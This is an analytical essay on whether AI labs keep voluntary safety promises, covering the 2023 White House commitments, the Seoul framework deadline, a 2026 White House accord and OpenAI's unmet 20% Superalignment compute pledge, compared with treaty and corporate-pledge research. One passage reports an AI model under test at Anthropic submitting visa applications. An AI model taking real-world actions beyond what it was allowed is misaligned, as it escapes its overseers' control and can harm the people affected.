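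A treaty's depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom drew on examples from arms control, trade and the environment, and readers who disagree about what would have happened without a given treaty can also disagree about how deep it was. The depth of an AI lab's promise is sometimes easier to judge. If a company was already running a test before it promised to run it, the promise was probably shallow, although it may still be useful if it stops the company from dropping the test later.

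George Downs and Michael Jones, in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), questioned whether a state has a single reputation. A government that fails to comply with an expensive pollution treaty may still be a reliable military ally, because the two commitments impose different burdens and matter to it to different degrees. They argued that a breach should mainly damage trust in agreements that the state values about as much or less, and that become harder or easier to keep for the same reasons. Their argument is mostly theoretical, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data fit it fairly well. A country that had backed down over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over something else had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges.

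So a lab that drops a promise to pause may still be trustworthy about its customers' data, since customers would leave if it weren't. Its other safety promises are less secure. Competition discourages labs from pausing, testing for longer and giving outside evaluators time with a model before release, and a lab that gave in to this pressure once will face it again. By Downs and Jones's reasoning, breaking any one of these promises should reduce trust in the others.

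### Companies that missed their own targets

Companies' climate targets resemble safety commitments more closely than treaties do, because they are usually voluntary and public and carry no fixed penalty. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020, using the companies' own reports to CDP, which collects climate disclosures. They counted a target as failed if the company reported on it to the end and missed it, and as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it early without having reached it but continued to report to CDP.

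| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

Of the 408 companies that did not report success, nearly four in five had stopped reporting on their targets. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, whose 2020 target did not appear in its financial statements in 2020. The airline had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

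Some of these disappearances were probably harmless, because the company had moved on to a more ambitious target. But among the vanished targets whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from disclosed emissions, 63% would have failed. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020. Jiang and colleagues also found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies whose targets had visibly failed rather than disappeared, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure.

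They then compared companies that missed their targets with companies that met them, before and after the results came out. They found no significant difference in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Investors had not reacted when companies first announced the targets either, so they seem to have given the targets little weight from the start. Journalists and rating agencies had responded to the announcements with more favorable coverage and higher ratings, but mostly didn't check whether companies met the targets.

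It is hard to tell from this whether people didn't care about the failures or didn't know about them. Three failures did reach the news, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and what followed suggests that ignorance may have been part of the reason. FedEx's and Kraft Heinz's shares did about 4% and 6% worse than expected over the roughly two weeks around the articles, though two falls in share price could easily have had other causes. Both companies also received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports, which suggests that companies could most easily avoid punishment by not reporting their failures.

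Emissions targets disappeared more often in countries with carbon pricing or mandatory environmental disclosure, possibly because failing openly would have done companies more harm. They disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions attracted more media coverage. Penalties for failure may therefore lead companies to abandon targets quietly unless someone also keeps a record of what they promised.

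Companies that set targets later also tended to have worse environmental records. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these companies had seen how little accountability there was and made promises they did not intend to keep. We should expect this pattern if opportunists learn from each other's unpunished breaches, although companies with poor records may have set targets late for other reasons, such as pressure from customers.

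The study has several limits. The companies reported their own results and were larger and cleaner than others that reported to CDP. With only 88 open failures, the study could have missed a small penalty. Share prices measured over three days also can't show a slow loss of trust.

An older study looked at whether a voluntary code changes what companies do. The American chemical industry's trade association adopted its Responsible Care programme in 1989, a few years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution goals and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

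King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), evaluated the chemical industry's Responsible Care program using pollution figures that American factories must report to the federal government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined the program were already dirtier than their peers, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly than companies that stayed out.

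The second result is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relies only on companies that joined or left partway through, and there were few of them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier. A cautious reading is that the programme did not make its members improve any faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could point to real progress that had little to do with the promise.

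King and Lenox think such a code can work as a smoke screen. Without it, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. Once they all sign the same document, a careless company looks much like a careful one. A shared AI safety pledge could have the same effect if every lab signs it and nobody checks whether they follow it.

In 2002 industry representatives told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that they had replaced the programme's old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme that outside parties would verify.

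### Trust after a lie

Studies of states and companies can't easily separate the harm done by bad conduct from the harm done by having promised better. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, separated the two in an experiment with 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22. In each of seven rounds, a participant received \$6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to \$18, and the partner then decided how much to give back. The researchers had secretly scripted the partner's choices, returning nothing in the first two rounds and \$9 in every later round.

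Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a message in which their partner promised to return \$12, and the other half received no message. Both groups had the same selfish partner, but only the first had been lied to. Before the third round, participants in each group received a promise that the partner would return \$9 every time from then on, an apology, both, or neither.

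Trust recovered well when participants had not been lied to. Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to the participants' choices and estimated that, without further messages, about 89% of those who had not been lied to would pass the money in the long run, compared with about 52% of those who had. Among people who had been lied to, an apology and a new promise together raised the estimate only to about 73%, and the estimates for these combinations are imprecise.

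A new promise raised the share of people who passed in the third round by 58 percentage points if the partner had not lied before, but by only about 7 points if the partner had. After the last round, participants rated their partner's trustworthiness and honesty on a scale where 7 was the most favourable.

| Message before round three | Rating without earlier lies | Rating after earlier lies |
|---|---|---|
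| None | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Apology | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| New promise | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Both | 4.9 | 2.6 |

The apology had no significant effect in either group. It was short and gave no explanation, so a fuller one might have done better.

In the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, "deception" meant that the partner made a promise and broke it at the next opportunity, twice in a row. This is close to a breach by a lab, but the partner offered none of the excuses that labs usually have, such as a change in circumstances or an announced revision. Participants had strong reason to think that at least the second promise was a lie when the partner made it. A lab that meant its promise and later gave way might regain trust more easily, though we can't tell from the experiment how much more easily.

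The design also made recovery easier than it often is in life. Even when participants kept the money, they learned what the partner would have returned, so those who had stopped trusting the partner still saw it behave well for five rounds. An employee who resigns over a broken promise, or a customer who moves to another company, may never see the later good behaviour. On the other hand, the participants had no history with their partner and only a few dollars at stake. When they heard that the seventh round would be the last, significantly fewer passed the money, even though some had a promise that explicitly covered that round. They evidently understood that the partner had less reason to keep its word when no more rounds would follow.

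### Applying the findings to AI labs

There are far fewer leading AI labs than companies with climate targets, so journalists can follow them more closely. A lab would therefore probably find it harder to drop a famous promise than the near-total silence about missed emissions targets suggests. That silence may be a better guide to what happens with minor promises, such as a promise to publish a particular report. Having few labs also makes it harder for customers to punish any of them, because the alternatives may have broken promises too.

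Emissions targets had due dates, but many AI safety commitments apply only once a model crosses a danger threshold, so nobody outside the company knows when to check whether it has kept them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies announce their climate results on fixed dates, as they do with earnings. AI labs could similarly report every year on each promise they have made, including the ones they have dropped.

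AI also changes much faster than the subjects of these studies. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo treated a country's record as fading over ten years. A lab's promise from three years ago may concern models it no longer sells and risks it now understands differently. Labs therefore have honest reasons to revise their commitments more often than governments revise alliances. But a dishonest lab can also keep citing new information as a reason to back out, and the experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz suggests that audiences will often accept it.

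The participants in the trust game saw exactly what their partner returned. King and Lenox could compare thousands of factories because the law required each one to report its emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI labs hold most of the evidence about their own models, including test results. Some breaches will therefore never become public, and others will become known only because an employee talked. We should expect labs that break commitments to lose less trust than they deserve to, and careful labs to gain too little.

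King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with one in American nuclear power, where an industry institute set safety standards for its members and, according to the researcher Joseph Rees, greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Like AI, the nuclear industry had few companies, but regulation had reduced the competition between them, and a federal agency with the power to close plants backed the institute. The institute twice gave the agency its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the agency ordered a shutdown. If an association of AI labs caught a member skipping its tests, then for many voluntary promises there would be no agency with similar power to report it to.

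## Promises to governments in 2023, 2024 and 2026

AI companies have made three well-known sets of voluntary safety promises to governments: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed all three. Officials in 2024 and 2026 could therefore check whether these companies had kept their earlier promises before deciding what to ask for.

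### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight promises. Eight more companies signed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming
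- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do and how they tested them
- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
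- use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. There was no penalty for breaking the promises, and nobody set up a way to monitor them, as Wang, Huang and colleagues pointed out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The Biden administration said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but it left office in January 2025.

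The July version also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4, so a company that never overtook the leaders could sign it and have almost no obligations. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

### How sixteen companies scored

Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using words from the original text, and checked all 16 signatories against them. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point if it had published enough by the end of 2024 to show that it had done what the indicator described. For example, only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required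 a company to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on the promise to secure model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on it, and none earned full marks.

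A low score may mean only that a company disclosed little. Apart from the promise to report publicly, the commitments did not require companies to publish what they were doing. A company might guard its model weights well but keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves.

Silence is a weaker excuse, though, for promises that depend on publicity. Half of the companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and a reward won't attract reports if nobody has heard of it. A company that promised to report publicly breaks that promise by staying silent. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven points for public reporting, which were for reporting its model's limitations and the uses it was suited to.

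High scores can also be misleading. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, largely because companies that don't make audio or image models got the points automatically. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company undercut them with other actions. The scores therefore don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour, which is the test Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have applied to a treaty.

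The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the early group's head start probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fitted the promises better.

Another possibility is that the early group scored well because it contained the biggest developers. All of its members except Inflection belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most advanced models, and those six took the top six places. Inflection scored 37%, below the September group's average, but it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, so its score is weak evidence either way. Still, a large lab with people to write safety documents will do well on a test of published documents no matter when it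 signs.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be more precise, that governments tailor them to each kind of company, and that the public be able to verify them. For example, companies could publish a report after six months on what they had done about each promise. The report could also show whether the promise had changed what the company did. This advice came too late for the Seoul summit, but about a year before the White House asked for promises again.

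### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments hosted an AI summit at which 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more, including Nvidia, joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

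That last promise went further than anything in the 2023 commitments, and the deadline let anyone check whether a company had published a framework. However, each company chose its own thresholds, so a cautious company and a reckless one could both comply with very different ones. Companies could also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information, and there was again no penalty for breaking the promise.

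The deadline worked fairly well without enforcement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so this part of the promise required little new from them. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs shortly before the summit or as it opened, and it is hard to believe they would all have chosen those weeks without the deadline. The French developer Mistral AI was among the signatories missing from METR's list.

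By then the governments seemed less interested in checking. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Breaking a promise carries an audience cost only if the audience still cares about the promise when it falls due, and two of the most important governments had moved on to other priorities within nine months.

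### xAI's draft framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the Paris deadline only in a narrow sense. On 10 February 2025, as the summit opened, it published an eight-page draft that applied to unspecified future models it was not yet developing. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, but 10 May passed without one. In July it released a new model, Grok 4, without a safety report. It published the finished framework on 20 August, more than six months after the Paris deadline, along with a model card describing Grok 4's safety tests.

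xAI could argue that a draft framework is still a framework, because the Seoul commitments did not rule out drafts. It had no similar excuse for missing the May date, which it had chosen for itself. This was a small breach, but an unusually clear one.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at xAI's competitor OpenAI, publicly called xAI's handling of safety for Grok 4 "completely irresponsible". His criticism may have helped to get the August documents published. In the month he made it, however, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to \$200 million. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which had all published frameworks on time, got contracts with the same maximum. The department was buying AI for defence and had no duty to reward companies for publishing safety documents on time, but the contracts gave no sign that the American government cared about the Seoul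 deadline.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published its framework on time, but critics accused it of releasing a model before publishing the safety information it had promised. In the 2023 commitments, companies promised to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every significant new model the commitments covered. In Seoul, they also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks and whether governments or other outsiders helped assess the risks.

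Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. In early April one of its product directors, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. Google had already opened the model to all free users of its chatbot. It published the first model card 22 days after the release, with little information about safety, and added details of its tests for dangerous capabilities on 28 April.

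In August 2025, a group of 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. They argued that Google could not avoid its obligations by calling a publicly available model experimental, and asked it to commit to a timetable for future safety reports. They also objected that Google had not disclosed whether any government had tested the model.

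Google told TIME that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers had checked the model. One was Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but Google confirmed that the institute received the model only after its public release.

Google's defence has some merit, because neither set of commitments gave a deadline for publishing the safety report after a release. But people need the report most when they are deciding whether to use a model, and Google's reading would let a company delay it for as long as it called the model experimental. Schelling expected a party in this position to look for a reinterpretation of its commitment that would persuade others. The parliamentarians were not persuaded, but the text was too vague for them to prove a breach.

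### Whether anyone paid for being late

Google and xAI both received bad press, and protesters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office. Neither company paid a fine, because the commitments did not provide for one. Both eventually published what their critics had asked for, so embarrassment may have had some effect. But they published the documents after people had started using the models, and the documents would have been most useful before then.

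The parliamentarians who signed the letter could do little more than complain. The British government had more power, since it had co-hosted the summit and could have proposed a law. But it also had a reason to avoid a quarrel, because its AI Security Institute relied on companies to share their models voluntarily. If a government punishes a company for testing too late, the company may stop sharing its models altogether. Alalawi and colleagues found a similar problem with regulators that gain nothing from enforcing the rules.

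Other companies could learn from these cases that a late framework or report would lead to a few critical articles. The cases offered less evidence of how governments would respond if a company ignored a threshold and released a model it knew to be dangerous, because no signatory had publicly admitted to doing that.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The accord followed a series of safety failures, and Basu wrote that it made self-regulation Washington's formal response to them (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

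The six signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Later reports, such as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, list SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX had bought earlier in the year. Amazon and Microsoft signed both earlier sets of commitments but not this one.

The accord is one page long and calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a company's models can do and how they behave
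- an internal team responsible for monitoring safety
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board, which reviews whether the company is complying

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, his AI adviser, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord had no deadlines, enforcer or penalty, although it mentioned possible future laws or regulations. The signatories' hopes for it varied. According to Basu, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who had been calling for slower AI development, told reporters that it was only "a start".

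The public can hold a company to a morally binding promise only if it finds out about a breach. The external auditor is the accord's most useful layer for this purpose, provided it can see enough and is free to report what it finds. But the company hires the auditor, which has a reason to be gentle if it wants to keep the client. The board committee is also part of the company it is supposed to check.

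The possibility of legislation might be a stronger incentive. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. If companies believe that breaches would bring a stricter law, they have a reason to comply even without a fine. But compliance under this threat is weak evidence of what they would do without it, which is Wolitzky's point about patient counterparties.

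### What the signatories have done since

In early October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it. The FTC can take companies to court for deceiving consumers, and it has done so when companies broke promises in their own privacy policies. It might be able to treat a broken safety promise the same way if it could show that the promise had misled customers. The accord is voluntary and would not help the FTC much.

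The task force first acted after an incident at Anthropic. A State Department spokesman said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). The task force then told labs to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). This at least suggests that the government was watching the signatories more closely than it had after 2023.

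On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for the accord's promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
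| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for a first compliance review by independent board members | 31 January 2027 |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which first reported the dates, as saying that the meeting added "heft" to the accord. The meeting does make some failures easier to spot. A company that has not hired an auditor by January will have missed a date it publicly agreed to, and it will not be able to blame a vague text the way Google did.

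The dates are less helpful for judging whether the companies have become safer. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The internal controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", which the companies and officials had not yet fully defined, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report on the meeting by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The companies promised only to "aim" for a meeting of the board committee. A careless lab could form a team, hire a lenient auditor, publish a plan and hold the meeting about as easily as a careful lab could, so doing these things on time would be a weak signal in Spence's sense.

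Only the requirement for minimum standards has much substance, and those standards are internal to each company. An auditor could compare a company's conduct with them, but a company with low standards would pass more easily. As of early December 2026, none of the accord's dates had arrived, so it was too early to tell which signatories would keep to it.

### Whether governments asked for more each time

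| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Eight broad actions on safety, security and trust | A published framework with danger thresholds | Four layers of control and auditing |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None at signing, then December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Outside check | None | Anyone can read the framework | An auditor hired by the company |
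| Penalty | None | None | None |

Governments asked companies for more precise promises in 2024 than in 2023. A promise to publish a framework with thresholds by February 2025 is much easier to check than a general promise to advance safety research. In 2026 the White House asked for more verification, because neither the 2023 nor the 2024 promises had required companies to hire an auditor to monitor model safety.

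But the 2026 accord did not build on the Seoul commitments as one might expect. None of its four layers sets a danger threshold or requires a company to stop at one. A government that had learned from the earlier promises could have asked an auditor to check whether each company was following the framework it had already published, which would have combined a specific promise with someone to verify it. Instead, the accord had companies write new internal standards, so auditors may check the companies against a different document from the one the public has read.

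The accord also falls short of what Wang and colleagues recommended. They wanted governments to write promises precisely, but the "critical areas" were still undefined more than two months after the signing. They wanted promises tailored to each kind of company, but Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same text as OpenAI. The auditors partly meet their third request, for verification, though the public can't use the audits to verify anything because it never sees them.

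Different governments wrote the three sets of promises, so they don't show one government gradually learning. The Trump administration was responding more to AI systems that had behaved dangerously than to companies that had published documents late. Those incidents probably contributed more to the demand for auditors than anything Google or xAI did in 2025.

Officials have also tried to get information that the public doesn't receive. Under an executive order of June 2026, companies could give national security agencies early access to their models most capable of hacking. This was voluntary too, and the government had no power to block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition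 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Secret reviews could make models safer if officials find problems and companies fix them, but they do much less to make a company's public promises credible. Customers, employees and rival labs can't punish a company for failing to follow a procedure they have never seen, so a company that ignores it risks only displeasing the officials involved.

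The only feature that all three sets of promises share is the lack of a penalty for breaking them. Companies would probably have been slower to sign if there had been one. The US federal government left it to individual states, starting with California, to attach penalties to some promises of this kind. If any of the six companies still has no auditor on 1 January 2027, the White House task force will have its first chance to respond to a missed deadline.

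## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power to alignment research

In July 2023, about two weeks before the White House announced its first set of commitments, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to dedicate 20% of its compute to the problem. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI. It comes mostly from expensive specialised chips, and labs rarely have as much as they want. A lab that spends a fifth of its compute on alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend, has less left for its products. Spending the compute would therefore be a costly signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, but promising to spend it was not, unless somebody could check whether OpenAI kept the promise.

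### What the 20% referred to

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. "Secured to date" seems to fix the amount as of July 2023. But "over the next four years" could describe either when OpenAI would spend the compute or when it would acquire it, and journalists interpreted it differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described the pledge as 20% of "today's secured computing power", while the South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI had "secured over the next four years". It is also unclear whether "secured" covered only chips already running or also capacity that suppliers had agreed to deliver later.

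The team didn't know how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune (Kahn, 2024), quotes a person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI's chips could supply 100 units of compute a year in July 2023, and that capacity then doubled every year. OpenAI would have 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth, or 1,500 in total.

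| What the promise might mean | Units for alignment in year one | Units over four years | Share of OpenAI's four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of one year of the July 2023 capacity, in equal parts | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same amount, nearly all in year four | 1 | 20 | 1.3% |

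Under the most generous reading of the pledge, alignment research would get 15 times as much compute as under the least generous. If OpenAI provided one unit of compute in the first year, it could be far behind or exactly on schedule, depending on the reading.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

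The announcement was also unclear about who would get the compute. Its opening lines mentioned the new team and dedicated the 20% to "this effort", so most readers would assume the compute was for that team. Further down, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute.

### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller share through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budget rounds, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. The vice president of research, Bob McGrew, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on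 using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but it lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then rehired him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work, so the team lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments about compute. This resembles Patell and Guest's type shift problem, in which a promise fails because the people behind it leave or change their minds. But another source said the shortage had been there from the start. If so, OpenAI withheld compute even while Sutskever was there to argue for it, which makes it harder to believe that the company ever meant to provide it promptly.

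Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (quoted in BTW Media). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over the research on long-term risks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024). OpenAI said that it had begun merging the team into its research groups weeks earlier (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

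Sutskever's departure is much weaker evidence about the pledge than Leike's. In his farewell message, quoted in Fortune (2024), he called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, Calcalist reported. But in May 2026, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said the Superalignment team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026).

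Dissolving the team didn't necessarily break the promise, because OpenAI could have given the same compute to the same people in other groups. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the new structure, although he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people building new models might have more influence on them. But once OpenAI scattered the researchers, nobody could compare a single team's compute with the pledge.

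Kahn's sources were anonymous, may have shared a grievance, and gave no exact figure for what the team had received. According to Tech Brew's summary, a later New Yorker investigation found that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That is close to the last row of the invented example, so OpenAI could argue that the team was on schedule when it closed, but hardly anyone who read the 2023 announcement would have expected that schedule.

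### OpenAI's answer to the senators

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had already thanked Leike publicly and written that they needed to "keep elevating" safety work. They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work on future ones.

In July 2024, five members of the US Senate (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour the 20% commitment. They asked what steps it was taking if the answer was yes, and what percentage of its compute it was using for AI safety research only if the answer was no.

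NDTV (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the senators the company would continue to uphold its 20% pledge. Kwon added that OpenAI had always meant the pledge to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. The next day, Altman wrote that at least 20% of the company's computing power would go to safety efforts "across the entire company".

OpenAI had a point, since it had written in 2023 that many teams would contribute, but it had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, which is a much narrower category than safety. The 2023 announcement described the new team's work as an addition to what OpenAI was already doing to make models like ChatGPT safer. If that existing work counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could keep much of its promise by doing what it would have done anyway, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call such a promise shallow.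 Kwon presented his answer as the promise's original meaning, but it had much the same effect as a revision.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still claim to be keeping even the original promise. If it saved nearly all of the compute for the final year, no outsider could have shown by December 2026 that it had broken the promise.

OpenAI has closed other teams that did related work. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified in the Musk case that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AI as capable as people. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the decision to disband Superalignment also came at that time, but news reports from May 2024 show that it came earlier. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the later closure of a seven-person group that OpenAI had created in 2024 to promote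 its mission. These accounts do not establish how much compute alignment research received.

Musk's lawsuit did not settle the matter either. He accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, a broader complaint than a missing share of compute. *Could anything but profit steer AI* reports that the jury found he had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits.

### What researchers and outsiders could do

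OpenAI used the announcement to recruit. It told machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!" A researcher with several offers could reasonably have chosen OpenAI because of the pledge, since computing power limits which experiments a team can run.

Researchers who learned that the compute wasn't coming could ask for more, complain to their managers or resign. A lawsuit would have been difficult because they would have had to show that a blog post bound their employer and prove what the 20% meant. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) cites a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left by August 2024.

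Resigning may be a weak punishment for this particular breach. Resignations hurt a lab that wants to keep its alignment researchers, but a lab that has decided to spend less on alignment may not mind losing some of them, and those who leave no longer ask for computing power.

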